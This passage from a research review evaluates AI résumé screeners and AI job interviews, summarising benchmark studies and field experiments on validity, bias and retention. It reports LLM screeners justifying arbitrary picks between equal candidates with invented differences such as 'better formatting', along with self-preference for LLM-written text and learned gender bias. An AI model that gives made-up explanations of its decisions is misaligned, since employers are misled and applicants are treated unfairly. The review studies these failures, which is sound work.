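The threshold can be a fixed number of applicants or a fixed score. With a fixed number, an applicant's chances depend on who else applied. With a fixed score, the shortlist grows and shrinks with the pool, and the employer has to know what a score of 70 means.

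If an application falls below the threshold, the software may reject it automatically or leave it for a recruiter, who may never open it. A recruiter usually takes over the applications above the threshold, and Li and colleagues say algorithms rarely make the final hiring decision. But biased recommendations can sway the people reviewing them, which makes human review a weaker safeguard. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of this problem with 528 people.

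Roy and colleagues propose strict rules for employers who want to make exceptions to job requirements. A recruiter may ask the system for an assessment, but only an authorised administrator may waive a requirement. The record should show the waiver so that nobody later assumes the applicant had the qualification.

### Keywords, past decisions and scoring guides

The oldest kind of scoring counts the words that a résumé shares with the advertisement. A common formula, TF-IDF, gives each shared word a weight of

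times it appears in the résumé × log(number of résumés / number containing the word).

If 900 of 1,000 résumés mention Excel and 50 mention accruals, one mention of accruals counts about 28 times as much as one of Excel. A refinement called BM25 gives less weight to repetition and adjusts for document length. Both formulas account for how rare a word is but not what it means. *AutoScreen-FW* (Xu, Yamamoto and Morishima, 2026) gives the example of a keyword system that fails to recognise "software developer" and "software engineer" as the same role. Keyword systems also give higher scores to applicants who copy the advertisement's vocabulary, whether or not they have done the work.

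A trained model learns from the employer's own records. Li and colleagues used logistic regression, which gives each feature of an application a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. They added a penalty that removes features with little predictive value. What such a model learns depends on the outcome it is trained to predict. If that outcome is whom recruiters will invite, the model learns to imitate recruiters. Training it to predict who will get the job after an interview can reveal recruiters' mistakes, but only using data on the people they chose to interview.

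Such models can also learn a firm's prejudices. A résumé screener at Amazon marked applicants down for the term "women", as in the captain of a women's crew team. These models also have little data for judging an applicant who resembles nobody the firm has interviewed.

An LLM can score résumés without any hiring records. The employer gives it the résumé, the job description and a scoring guide. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used a 1 to 10 scale on which 10 means very close alignment in all key areas, 7 means strong alignment in most, 5 means the applicant meets some key requirements, and 1 means little or no alignment. The guide doesn't define the other six scores or rank the requirements by importance, so the LLM has to fill those gaps with what it learned from its training text.

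Employers can also give an LLM a more detailed scoring guide. *AutoScreen-FW*, a system for graduate hiring in Japan, prompts an LLM to act as a careers adviser with 25 years of experience and includes a few sample résumés. The LLM then scores each new résumé from 0 to 10 on content, structure and language. Japanese employers often hire graduates for potential rather than experience, and their application forms ask open questions about motivation and student life. But many of the scoring criteria concern the writing, such as putting the conclusion first, being concise and avoiding typing errors, and applicants can quickly meet these by using an LLM themselves.

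LLM screeners can recognise that two job titles mean the same thing, which is an advance on keyword search. Their typical failures are scores that change with wording or order, and explanations that sound reasonable but are false. Zhao and Wei note that working systems add newer models to keyword search and hard filters, so the LLM may never assess an applicant whom a crude filter has removed.

### Pairs with a known better candidate

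Castleman and colleagues made pairs of résumés in which one candidate was known to be better, starting from 186 job descriptions in 25 categories. For each description, they had an LLM write a base résumé that met exactly the required qualifications. They then removed one to three of these to make a weaker candidate, or added one to three preferred qualifications to make a stronger one. They also made equally qualified pairs by rewording the base résumé and giving the two versions different signs of race and gender, such as names or awards. The screener could pick either candidate or abstain.

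They tested two properties. Criterion validity means that relevant qualifications affect the decision, and they measured it as

unequal pairs in which the screener picks the better candidate / all unequal pairs.

Discriminant validity means that irrelevant details don't affect the decision, and the measure is

equal pairs in which the screener abstains / all equal pairs.

A screener needs both. One that always abstained would score 100% on equal pairs and zero on unequal ones.

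The table gives results for seven of the nine models. The ranges reflect whether Claude or Gemini wrote the résumés. The last column covers software engineering jobs only.

| Model | Correct, one qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart | Abstained on equal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 94–96% | 98% | 99% |
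| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 84–93% | 91–95% | 90% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 74–77% | 73–81% | 18% |

Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with 96% correct on average. In 93% of its mistakes, it abstained when it should have chosen, so it picked the weaker candidate in only about 3 of every 1,000 pairs. Llama 3.3 70B scored well on equal pairs mainly because it abstained often, including on a quarter of the unequal software engineering pairs.

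The first column probably matters most for a popular vacancy, where many applicants near the cut-off will differ by a single qualification. Even the best model failed to pick the better candidate in 7% to 13% of the pairs in that column. An employer that needs a complete ranking also has to resolve the abstentions, and choosing at random would be wrong half the time.

Models did worse when the candidates were equally qualified. Across all the jobs, most models picked one candidate in more than a tenth of these pairs instead of treating them as equal. Some of their explanations described the qualifications as the same but justified the choice with an invented difference, such as "better formatting" when both résumés were formatted in much the same way. The paired résumés differed in wording as well as in signs of race and gender, so either could have led to an arbitrary choice.

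The synthetic résumés also made the task easier than it would be in practice. When Castleman and colleagues altered real résumés from an internet forum in the same way, the share of correct choices fell by an average of 9 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4's share fell from 97% to 92% on software engineering jobs, and it abstained on 82% of equal pairs instead of 95%. No pair required a trade-off between different skills, such as payroll against tax.

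### Newer models and the form of the question

The models in that test date from 2024 and 2025, and larger and newer models generally did better. The newest comparable test, by Roy and colleagues in November 2026, suggests that much of the problem remains, at least for four open-weight models (which anyone can download and run): DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. Neither study covers the strongest commercial models of late 2026.

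Roy and colleagues built 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India, using Castleman and colleagues' method of adding and removing qualifications. Each model judged every résumé 20 times. They extended the method by asking for the judgement in six ways: shortlist or reject, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two résumés, and a ranking of four.

Yes-or-no decisions were the least sensitive to changes in qualifications, and scores out of 100 were the most sensitive. For a backend software job, MiniMax-M3 gave the base résumé an average score of 72. The score fell to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 when they added three preferred ones. When asked for a yes-or-no decision, the model shortlisted all three versions every time, so an employer using only that format would not have seen the difference.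 *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), a study of racial bias in 14 models, also allows only "yes" or "no" answers.

The same score can mean different things in different models. Roy and colleagues found that the cut-off that best reproduced each model's own shortlisting decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 73 for the other two. A résumé with a score of 65 would therefore usually pass with the first two models and fail with the others. If an employer set a cut-off of 65 and its software supplier then switched models, the hiring standard would change without anyone deciding to change it.

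All four models reliably noticed added qualifications when filling in checklists, which should be the easiest format because the LLM only has to mark each qualification as present, absent or unclear. When three required qualifications were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected the removal 87% of the time and MiniMax-M3 only 26%. Some of the misses may be debatable, since 15 human experts who checked the materials agreed with the intended judgements 81% of the time on average, but that can't explain the gap between the two models, because they read the same résumés.

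The models did worst when comparing résumés with each other. All four picked the stronger résumé more often when it appeared second, by 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and by 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When it appeared first, these two models picked it less than half the time. When the models ranked four résumés, the strongest was most likely to be ranked first if it was listed last. An employer can avoid this problem by scoring each résumé separately, or reduce it by running every comparison in both orders and treating contradictory results as a tie.

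### The same facts in different words

Applicants with the same experience describe it differently, and a good screener should give them similar scores. In September 2026, Chen and Xiao tested this in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*. They invented six candidates for each of 17 occupations: two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified. They wrote each candidate's résumé as bullet points and then made four other versions. One added repetitive summaries, another turned the bullets into paragraphs, a third had the polished tone of AI writing, and the fourth imitated parsing errors. An automatic check rejected versions that had lost facts or gained skills, leaving 505 of the 510 résumés.

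Each model scored the résumés one at a time, so order could not affect the result. Validity was the share of unequal pairs in which the better candidate got the higher score. The flip rate was the share of pairs whose result changed when both résumés switched from bullet points to another version.

| Screener | Validity | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 30% |
| Mistral 7B | 64% | 41% |
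| Gemma 2 2B | 58% | 46% |
| BM25 (keywords) | 49% | 4% |
| TF-IDF (keywords) | 48% | 5% |

Chen and Xiao describe the flips as reversals, which overstates them, because their formula also counts changes between a tie and a narrow preference. In each occupation, three of the 15 possible pairs were of equally qualified candidates, where a tie is the right answer and a change of one point is enough to break it. So Llama 3.1 8B's verdict changed in 30% of pairs, but the winner and loser swapped places in fewer.

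The keyword formulas were stable but nearly useless. Their stability is partly an artefact of the rewriting, which kept many of the phrases the formulas search for. A real applicant who rewrote her résumé would probably change some of those phrases.

For one further model, Qwen2.5 7B, simulated parsing errors changed the result in 47% of pairs, AI polish in 40% and padding in 25%. If this pattern holds more widely, a plain single-column file may help an applicant as much as careful wording. Chen and Xiao treat these figures as illustrative because the model was not clearly better than the keyword formulas at finding the stronger candidate.

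All the models in this study were at least one to two years old and small, with at most about 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Large models would probably be steadier. Set-up also mattered a great deal. Giving Llama 3.1 8B its instructions in the chat format it was trained on raised its validity from 62% to 78%. An employer could lose that much through a configuration mistake without noticing.

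### Résumés written by the screener's own model

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that LLMs tend to choose text written by LLMs, especially text they wrote themselves. This consistent sensitivity to wording can do more harm than random sensitivity, which would sometimes help and sometimes hurt every applicant.

The researchers took 2,245 résumés that job seekers had posted on a résumé-building site before LLMs became common. They deleted the summary at the top of each one and had an LLM write a new summary from the rest. They then gave the same LLM only the two summaries, in random order, and had it choose the stronger one. Both summaries described the same person, so the candidate's qualifications were the same in each comparison.

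Self-preference is the percentage of comparisons in which the LLM chose its own summary minus the percentage in which it chose the other. It runs from −100% to 100%, with zero meaning no preference. Before any adjustment, it was between 26% and 98% for eight of the nine models. LLMs may simply write better summaries, so Xu and colleagues adjusted statistically for features such as length, tone, sentence structure and overlap with the rest of the résumé. After this adjustment, the five larger models still had a self-preference of 67% to 82%. GPT-4o had the highest, at 82%, which means it would choose its own summary about 91 times in 100 if these features were equal.

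These adjustments can't capture everything that makes a summary good, so 18 people also judged some of the pairs without knowing who had written each summary. The three models tested this way consistently chose their own summaries even where the human judges preferred the original. This is fairly convincing evidence that LLMs and people judge summaries differently, though each person saw only 30 pairs.

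"Self-preference" may not be quite the right name, because the adjusted preference was much weaker when the alternative came from another LLM rather than a person. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own text by 12% over GPT-4o's and by 15.5% over Llama 3.3 70B's, while GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's text to its own. Most of the advantage seems to come from using any capable LLM, with a smaller and less predictable gain from using the same one as the employer. Applicants seldom know which model an employer uses, but they can probably get most of the advantage without knowing. Those who write their own summaries would still be at a disadvantage.

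To estimate the effect on a shortlist, Xu and colleagues ran a simulation in 24 occupations. In each round they entered five people twice each, once with the original summary and once with a summary written by the evaluating LLM. The LLM then picked four of the ten entries. Depending on the occupation, entries with its own summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be picked. The gap was widest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and narrowest in fields such as agriculture and car repair.

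These figures probably exaggerate the advantage in real hiring. The simulated pool included each applicant twice, so style had more influence than it would among people with different careers. In the main experiment, the LLM saw only the résumé's summary. Applicants also often ask an LLM to polish a summary they have written rather than write a new one. When Xu and colleagues tested polished summaries, the preference was generally smaller, although it still exceeded 90% for some models.

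Employers can reduce the bias with simple changes. Telling the LLM to ignore whether a human or an AI wrote the text lowered the adjusted preference from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 72% to 60% for DeepSeek-V3. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote lowered it to between 23% and 30% for all three. However, the vote could also make screening less accurate, because the two small models can outvote the large one, and small models are often worse at recognising the better candidate, as Llama 3.1 8B was in Castleman and colleagues' test.

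All nine models are now old, and nobody has shown how strongly current ones favour their own writing. Two accounts assistants with the same three years of experience could still get different results because only one used an LLM to write their résumé.

### What trained screeners achieved in real firms

The tests so far use artificial choices, so evidence on real hiring has to come from older systems, which firms trained on their own records.

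*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports the best experiment. A large company trained a model to predict which applicants for software engineering jobs would pass its interviews. In randomly selected cases, the model overrode the company's experienced screeners, so some applicants got interviews only because the model had chosen them. The interviewers did not know whether the model or the screeners had chosen an applicant.

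Applicants picked only by the model were 14% more likely to pass the interview and get an offer than those picked by both the model and the screeners. They were also 18% more likely to accept the offer, and those who joined were more productive by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. If productivity follows a bell curve, a random hire from the model-only group would outperform a random hire from the other group about 56% to 61% of the time.

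The gains came largely from unconventional applicants, including people from less prestigious colleges and people with no referral or previous experience. According to Cowgill, the model could learn to favour them from the firm's past decisions because the screeners had been inconsistent. They usually rejected such applicants but occasionally let one through, perhaps because of a good mood, and the records showed that these people often passed the interview. If the screeners had always rejected them, the model would have had no such successes to learn from and would have repeated their bias.

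A simple formula with a few variables could recover 70% to 90% of the productivity gain. The screeners went wrong by giving a few facts the wrong weight.

Li and colleagues studied a Fortune 500 firm's applicants for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. They never put their models into use, so their results are estimates from past data. They estimated that the firm would have hired 32% of the applicants selected for interviews by their conventional model, compared with 10% of those its recruiters actually interviewed.

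Li and colleagues had to guess what would have happened to applicants who were not interviewed to get that figure, so they gave extra weight to similar applicants who were. If one in 20 applicants of some type got an interview, each of those interviewed stands in for 20. The method fails if recruiters noticed something promising that the data do not record. Li and colleagues think this unlikely because recruiters saw little beyond the résumé. They also point out that the firm assigned applicants to screeners at random, and that applicants picked by strict screeners did no better afterwards than those picked by lenient ones.

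In one study, a conventional model would have cut the share of interviews going to Black and Hispanic applicants from 9.4% to 4.2%. A second model, which gave applicants a bonus when its prediction about them was uncertain, would have raised the share to 24.3%. If two applicants had the same predicted chance of being hired, it picked the one whose prediction was less certain, because the firm would learn more from that interview. An estimated 27% of the applicants it selected would have been hired.

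A hiring rate still reflects the opinion of the firm's own interviewers. Li and colleagues had data on performance ratings and promotions for only a small subset of the people hired. Among these, their models' scores tracked later performance better than the scores of a model that imitated the recruiters. This is encouraging, but it is far weaker evidence than Cowgill's.

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The study is relevant to what happens after software makes a recommendation, although the test did not screen résumés. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. Managers who appeared to overrule the test more often, when choosing from similar applicants, made worse hires on average, though they may have had good reasons in individual cases.

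Together these studies are reasonable evidence that a model trained on a firm's own outcomes can screen résumés better than its human screeners. They do not show the same for an LLM given a scoring guide. Cowgill's model learned from one company's interview results which kinds of applicants its screeners underrated, and a general LLM does not have that information unless the employer supplies it.

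### LLM scores and job performance

As of December 2026, no published study appears to link an LLM's scores of real applicants' résumés to their later job performance. Existing studies measure earlier outcomes. *Human and LLM-Based Resume Matching*, by Vaishampayan, Leary and colleagues, compared GPT-4's ratings of 736 real résumés with human ratings. RecruitBench, a benchmark by Sood, tests whether a model can predict which candidates will advance to an interview.

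There is also little evidence that human ratings of résumés predict job performance, so an LLM could agree closely with recruiters and still predict performance poorly. *Resumes for Selection* (2025) compared recruiters' ratings with later performance and turnover for 40 nurse applicants in the United States and 204 sales applicants in China, and its subtitle reports "little evidence of criterion validity".

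*Hiring on Soft Skills or Qualifications* (Garlick and colleagues, 2026), a registered study, is following up an experiment that ran on a large online jobs platform from late 2022 to the end of 2024. The experiment varied how much weight an algorithm gave to different criteria when recommending applicants, and the follow-up will measure retention, performance and wages. The results should show which criteria are worth scoring, whatever software does the scoring.

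The more direct test is a randomised trial by Ali and colleagues (2026), in *AI Integration in Hiring*, which they registered in August 2026. It will assign 1,304 applicants to four equal groups of 326:

| | Conventional review of CVs | AI assessment, then recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| No AI training for applicants | 326 | 326 |
| AI training for applicants | 326 | 326 |

This design can separate the effect of AI screening from that of teaching applicants to use AI, and show whether the two work better or worse together. The main outcomes are test results, CV scores and interview results. Secondary outcomes include performance reviews after 3, 6 and 12 months, managers' satisfaction, productivity and retention.

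The trial is under way and has no results yet. Assignment runs until the end of May 2027 and the study until the end of December 2027. Unless the researchers extend the study, only people hired by the end of 2026 will have a 12-month review before it ends.

The trial may also be too small to show whether the screening improves job performance, which can be measured only for people who are hired. If one applicant in ten were hired, each kind of screening would yield about 65 employees. With groups of that size, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about half a standard deviation (2.8 × √(2/65) = 0.49). Cowgill's model achieved an improvement of 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, so the trial could miss one of the same size.

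## Interviews conducted by AI

An AI interview gives the employer evidence beyond what applicants have written in their résumés, because they have to answer follow-up questions about what they have just said. Researchers have tested such interviews in two sets of field experiments with real job applicants. In the Philippines, a firm hired more people when it used an AI interviewer, and they stayed about as long as those hired after a human interview. In software hiring, recruiters who had reports from AI interviews picked applicants who did better in the final interview, but nobody has tracked how well those applicants did on the job.

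### From job description to report

AI Recruiter, a system from the vendor micro1, draws a list of skills from the job description and plans an opening question for each. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) describes a conversation of 30 to 40 minutes, with a short coding task for technical jobs. After each answer, the system can ask follow-up questions about the applicant's understanding of the subject and practical experience with it.

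For the accounts assistant's job, the plan might include closing the monthly books. If an applicant says she records costs even when the bill hasn't arrived, the AI could ask how she would estimate an electricity bill and what she would do if the actual bill were higher. Someone who has done the work can usually answer, but someone who copied the phrase from the advertisement may have little to say. Follow-up questions like these aren't possible when applicants record answers to set questions.

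A spoken interview also needs software that turns the applicant's speech into text and reads the LLM's replies aloud. Jabarian and Henkel (*Voice AI in Firms*, 2025) point out that the delays in these linked systems add up and long pauses can make applicants uncomfortable. Accents and background noise can also cause errors in the transcript, and an applicant may lose marks for something she did not say.

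After the interview, an LLM in micro1's system reads the transcript and any code and rates each skill as Not Familiar, Junior, Mid-level or Senior. The recruiter gets a report with these ratings, an overall score from 0 to 100, a score from automated proctoring, and a link to the video and transcript. Aka and colleagues say that recruiters mostly don't use the link, so they rely on the ratings. micro1 keeps its prompts and its method of combining the ratings secret.

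According to CXR's *Solutions Spotlight on AspenTechLabs*, the recruitment software firm Greenhouse sets up its voice interviewer with recruiters and hiring managers beforehand, and its reports include scores against a rubric and flags for suspicious behaviour. An employer can also use the AI only to ask the questions and have people do all the judging, as the firm in the Philippines did.

### An experiment with 70,000 applications

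Jabarian and Henkel worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. The jobs pay about $280 to $435 a month. Between March and June 2025 the firm received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. A computer assigned 40,103 of these to an AI voice agent, 13,557 to a human interviewer and 13,396 to a choice between the two. The researchers had registered this design in *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) the day before the first applications arrived. The firm had no role in the analysis, but Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post there after the study.

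The AI and the human recruiters used the same interview guide. The guide covered up to 14 topics, such as work experience and willingness to work shifts, and allowed follow-up questions. Applicants who completed the interview then took a test of English and analytical skills. In every case, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to make an offer. The experiment therefore tested how well AI conducts interviews, but not how well it judges applicants.

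The latest version of *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports 12% more job offers after AI interviews, with more people starting work and more staying. The August 2025 version gives the exact counts behind these results. Most of the firm's recruiters did not expect the increase in retention. In a survey after the experiment, 48% predicted that people interviewed by the AI would be less likely to stay, and only 13% predicted that they would be more likely to.

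| Share of all applicants assigned | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 1.12 |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 1.18 |
| Still in the job after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 1.17 |

All three differences are far too large to be due to chance. The retention gain varies slightly by version, and CXR's *When AI Becomes a Labor Market Actor* (2026) reports it as 18%.

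### More hires, who stayed about as long

The 17% increase in retention is easy to misread. It compares shares of all applicants, including the nine in ten who never got an offer. The share still in the job after a month therefore rises when the firm hires more people, even if none of them stays longer. Dividing each ratio by the one before it separates the steps:

starts per offer: 1.18 / 1.12 ≈ 1.05

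people staying a month per start: 1.17 / 1.18 ≈ 0.99

People offered a job after an AI interview were about 5% more likely to start it than those offered one after a human interview. Among those who started, there was no visible difference in retention. After a month, 626 of 763 starters (82.0%) in the human group and 2,172 of 2,653 (81.9%) in the AI group were still in the job. The second ratio would be 1.00 if the retention figure used were 18% instead of 17%.

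Summaries of the study have blurred this distinction. *When Consistency Beats Intelligence*, a commentary on the January 2026 version, says that applicants interviewed by AI stayed 18% longer, but that figure compares how many applicants were in the job after a month. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* says that among people who accepted an offer and started, those interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to stay for 30 days. In the 2025 paper, that comparison (60.07% against 56.52%) covers everyone who accepted an offer, including people who never started, and the difference comes from how many of them started.

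It is unclear why more of the applicants interviewed by AI started work. Applicants accepted offers about equally often, at 92% after an AI interview and 94% after a human one. The increase came after they accepted, when some people fail background or medical checks and others do not appear for training.

### Whether the matches were better

For every 1,000 applicants, using the AI interviewer led to about 10 more people starting the job and about 8 more still working there after a month. The retention figures show no sign that the extra hires were weaker or more likely to leave or lose their jobs, as they probably would have been if recruiters had simply become more lenient. In each group, about 41% of those who left did so involuntarily, mostly because of absence or failed performance checks.

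However, these figures would reveal a drop in the extra hires' quality only if it were large. They make up about 15% of the AI group's starters. If 70% of the extra hires had stayed for a month instead of 82%, the group's average would have fallen by 1.8 percentage points, barely more than the standard error of 1.6. Benzell and Fradkin discuss the same problem in *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?*, an episode of their economics podcast. Fradkin thinks the two methods mostly selected the same people, so comparing dismissals has little power to detect a difference in the few extra hires.

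A month is also a short time in an industry where up to 60% of workers leave each year. Benzell says about 2% of applicants in the human group were still in the job after 120 days, which would mean more than half of those who started had left by then.

The 2026 version adds productivity data, which show no decline. Zhao and Wei point out that only some of the hires had performance records, and that the three performance measures covered different sets of workers and months. The result makes a large fall in quality less likely but doesn't show an improvement.

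Jabarian told Chicago Booth that AI interviews draw out information that "predicts real match quality". The higher share of offers that led to a start partly supports this, but the equal retention among starters does not. The evidence fits better with AI interviews producing more matches of about the same quality.

More matches are valuable to a firm like PSG, which has a steady supply of vacancies and makes an offer to anyone above a certain standard. They would do little for the manufacturer with one vacancy for an accounts assistant, unless the best applicant was also better than the one it would otherwise have found. PSG could have raised its standard after AI interviews and hired as many people as before, which might have given it better employees, but the experiment didn't test this.

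### Why recruiters made more offers

Jabarian and Henkel think the AI gave recruiters better information because its interviews were more uniform. If a recruiter asks one applicant about night shifts and forgets to ask another, the two are hard to compare fairly. In the 2026 version, they call the AI's approach "controlled variance", meaning that it adapted its questions to each applicant but stayed closer to the guide than people did. This fits the older research in which structured interviews predicted job performance much better than unstructured ones.

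In the transcripts, half the AI interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. According to *When Consistency Beats Intelligence*, the AI also followed the guide's order of topics more closely, with a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.33 for human recruiters.

Human recruiters covered fewer topics partly because they ended about a quarter of their interviews early when the applicant did not meet some requirement, such as living close enough to the office. The AI did this in about 7% of its interviews. If an applicant cannot get to work, a recruiter who stops after two topics may have lost no useful information.

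Jabarian and Henkel also analysed the applicants' language. In human interviews, recruiters were more likely to make an offer when there were more exchanges and the applicant used a richer vocabulary. They were less likely to make one when the applicant asked many questions or often said things like "yes" and "mm-hmm" while listening. AI interviews had more of the features linked to offers and fewer of those linked to rejections. These results only show what recruiters favour, because the researchers did not test whether people who talk this way are better at the job.

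Among applicants who came in person, recruiters scored AI interviews higher on average than human ones, mainly because they gave more medium scores and fewer low ones. But those scores had less influence on their decisions. A score one standard deviation higher went with a 9.1-percentage-point higher chance of an offer after a human interview, but only 4.4 points after an AI interview, where recruiters relied more on the English test. If AI interviews were more informative, recruiters should have relied on them more. Perhaps they did not fully trust interviews they had not conducted themselves.

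Faster interviews may also have contributed to the extra offers. The AI was available at any hour, so applicants could talk to it as soon as they received the invitation. Among people who applied remotely and later started work, the average wait for a first interview attempt was 0.56 days with the AI and 1.93 days with a human. Fradkin suspects that people interview better while they are still keen, and considers this a serious confounder. Because the AI made interviews both faster and more uniform, the experiment can't separate the two effects.

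The firm did not hire faster with the AI. The median time from application to first day at work was 22 days with it and 19 without it. Recruiters took longer to get to interviews they hadn't conducted, and the median time from first contact to offer was 6.7 days after AI interviews, compared with 2.6 days after human ones.

### Refusals, failures and applicants' preferences

In about 5% of the AI interviews, the applicant ended the conversation because they did not want to talk to an AI. The system had technical problems in another 7%. The AI group's results include these applicants, so the 12% gain in offers already accounts for them. A more reliable system might produce a larger gain.

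When applicants could choose, 78% picked the AI. The share was higher among those who had applied remotely (82%) than among those who came in person (69%). Convenience probably explains much of the preference for the AI, since it could interview people at a time that suited them. The procedure may also have favoured the AI, because the AI itself phoned anyone who had not chosen in time, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted.

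Applicants who chose the AI did slightly worse on the tests than those who chose a human, averaging 3.14 rather than 3.37 out of 6 in English and 47.5 rather than 49.8 out of 100 in analytical skills. An employer that offers the choice may therefore learn something about applicants from what they choose. Jabarian and Reshidi have since studied what the choice reveals, and Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes their research.

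Applicants rated AI and human interviews similarly, although they found the AI less natural. Fewer reported gender discrimination after AI interviews (3.3%) than after human interviews (6.0%). Only 14% of those invited completed the survey, so these answers may not represent all applicants.

Whether the AI saves money depends mostly on local wages. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs about $2.50 in a low-wage country such as the Philippines and $6.40 in a high-wage one, compared with $1.30 to $3.00 for an AI interview. If the AI is priced mid-range and costs $10,000 to set up, an employer would break even after about 24,000 interviews in the low-wage country and 2,300 in the high-wage one. The calculation leaves out the time recruiters spend reviewing AI interviews, so the savings may be smaller.

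### Choosing finalists with an interview report

Aka and colleagues studied a different use, in which the employer adds an AI interview before the recruiter draws up a shortlist. Two of the four authors, Ansari and Yazdani, are affiliated with micro1, whose product they tested. The August 2026 version of their paper reports two experiments.

One experiment measured how much an AI interview report adds to résumé screening. The researchers advertised four technical jobs and invited all 4,323 applicants to an AI interview, which 1,108 completed. They randomly divided those who completed it into two groups. For one group, recruiters saw the résumé and a score for how well its keywords matched the job. For the other, recruiters also saw the AI interview report. The recruiters shortlisted 140 people, of whom 108 turned up for interviews with hiring managers, who didn't know which group anyone came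 from.

If no-shows count as failures, 46% of the finalists chosen by recruiters who saw the report passed, compared with 28.6% of the others. The difference is 17.5 percentage points with a standard error of 8.5, so the plausible range is about 1 to 34 points. These recruiters chose people with slightly lower résumé scores but better interview ratings. About 48% of their finalists had at least a Mid-level rating in every skill, compared with 23% of the other finalists.

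Even that wide range may be too narrow. The most candidates any recruiter reviewed was 266, which is also the number of front-end engineers in the group without reports, so one recruiter seems to have drawn up that entire shortlist. If the other shortlists also had one recruiter each, some of the gap could reflect differences in skill between a handful of recruiters, which the standard error does not account for.

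The other experiment tested the whole process on a vacancy for a junior front-end engineer, which drew 34,493 applicants. The researchers randomly assigned 25,536 of them to a process that began with an AI interview and the other 8,957 to the usual résumé screening. Recruiters shortlisted 35 people from each group, and 19 from the AI interview group passed the final interview, compared with 12 from the résumé screening group.

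That 20-point difference amounts to only seven people. The standard error is 11.8 points, so the plausible range is from about −3 to 43, and a gap this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. Adjusting for differences between the finalists raises the estimate to 26.2 points and makes chance a less likely explanation, but in a sample of 70 people, a result that needs adjustment to look convincing is fragile. The pass rates in the World Economic Forum article probably come from an earlier analysis of this experiment.

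The recruiters in the AI process also had a larger pool to choose from. Aka and colleagues calculate that this alone could have added as much as 4.5 points. The résumé score was also a weak comparison, because one applicant in eight tied for the highest score. That left recruiters in the conventional group with about 1,100 equally ranked people for 35 places. A better résumé screener might have narrowed the gap.

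### The three-quarters who did not finish

Only 25% of the people invited to an AI interview in the front-end experiment completed it. Recruiters could still shortlist the other 19,133 but ignored them. The AI process therefore gave recruiters more information and removed most of the applicants, and the experiment is too small to separate the two effects.

Résumé score, education, experience and gender together explain less than 1% of the variation in who finishes. Women were about 1.5 percentage points more likely than men to drop out, and people with more experience were also slightly more likely to do so.

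Motivation may explain more of it. Five months later, the researchers looked up 3,641 of the applicants on LinkedIn. Of those who had finished the AI interview but failed it, 21.1% had a new job, compared with 16.0% of those who never finished. Neither group got this job, so the difference suggests that those who finished were looking for work more actively. Some of those who didn't finish may have been content with the jobs they had.

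If so, completing the interview is a signal that takes effort, as a tailored letter used to be, because applicants who do it themselves still spend more than half an hour on it. It seems to signal interest more than ability. After the researchers controlled for résumé score and the other observed characteristics, applicants whom a model expected to do well in the interview were no more likely to finish it.

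The burden falls mainly on applicants. About 6,400 people spent roughly 4,200 hours on interviews for this one vacancy. Aka and colleagues estimate that the process reduced recruiters' work from 160 hours to 82, so each hour that recruiters saved took about 53 hours of applicants' time. Dropout is also a concern in recorded interviews, where applicants have nobody to talk to.

### Skills on the résumé but not in the interview

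The front-end job required React, JavaScript and CSS, which are tools for building web pages. About 21% of the people who completed the interview listed at least one of these on their résumé but were rated Not Familiar with it, the lowest rating. About 12% did so for at least two and 7.5% for all three. Among 720 earlier applicants for various jobs on micro1's platform, 21.6% listed at least one skill on their résumé but were rated Not Familiar with it.

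To check the AI's ratings, the researchers hired an experienced developer with no ties to micro1 to read 60 transcripts without seeing those ratings. The developer agreed with the AI on 96.1% of 180 judgements about whether the applicant had shown any skill. In the other seven, the AI had credited a skill that the developer found no evidence of, so by this standard the AI was slightly lenient.

Aka and colleagues call these cases misreporting, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The developer's agreement with the AI shows that the AI judged the transcripts correctly, but both read the same conversations, so it doesn't show that the interview gave every applicant a fair chance. Some of the 7.5% who showed none of the three skills may have had them but answered poorly because of nerves or a bad connection. Still, it is useful for an employer to know that an applicant couldn't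 answer any questions about a tool on their résumé, and a recruiter could follow up with a short call before rejecting anyone.

### The jobs that the evidence covers

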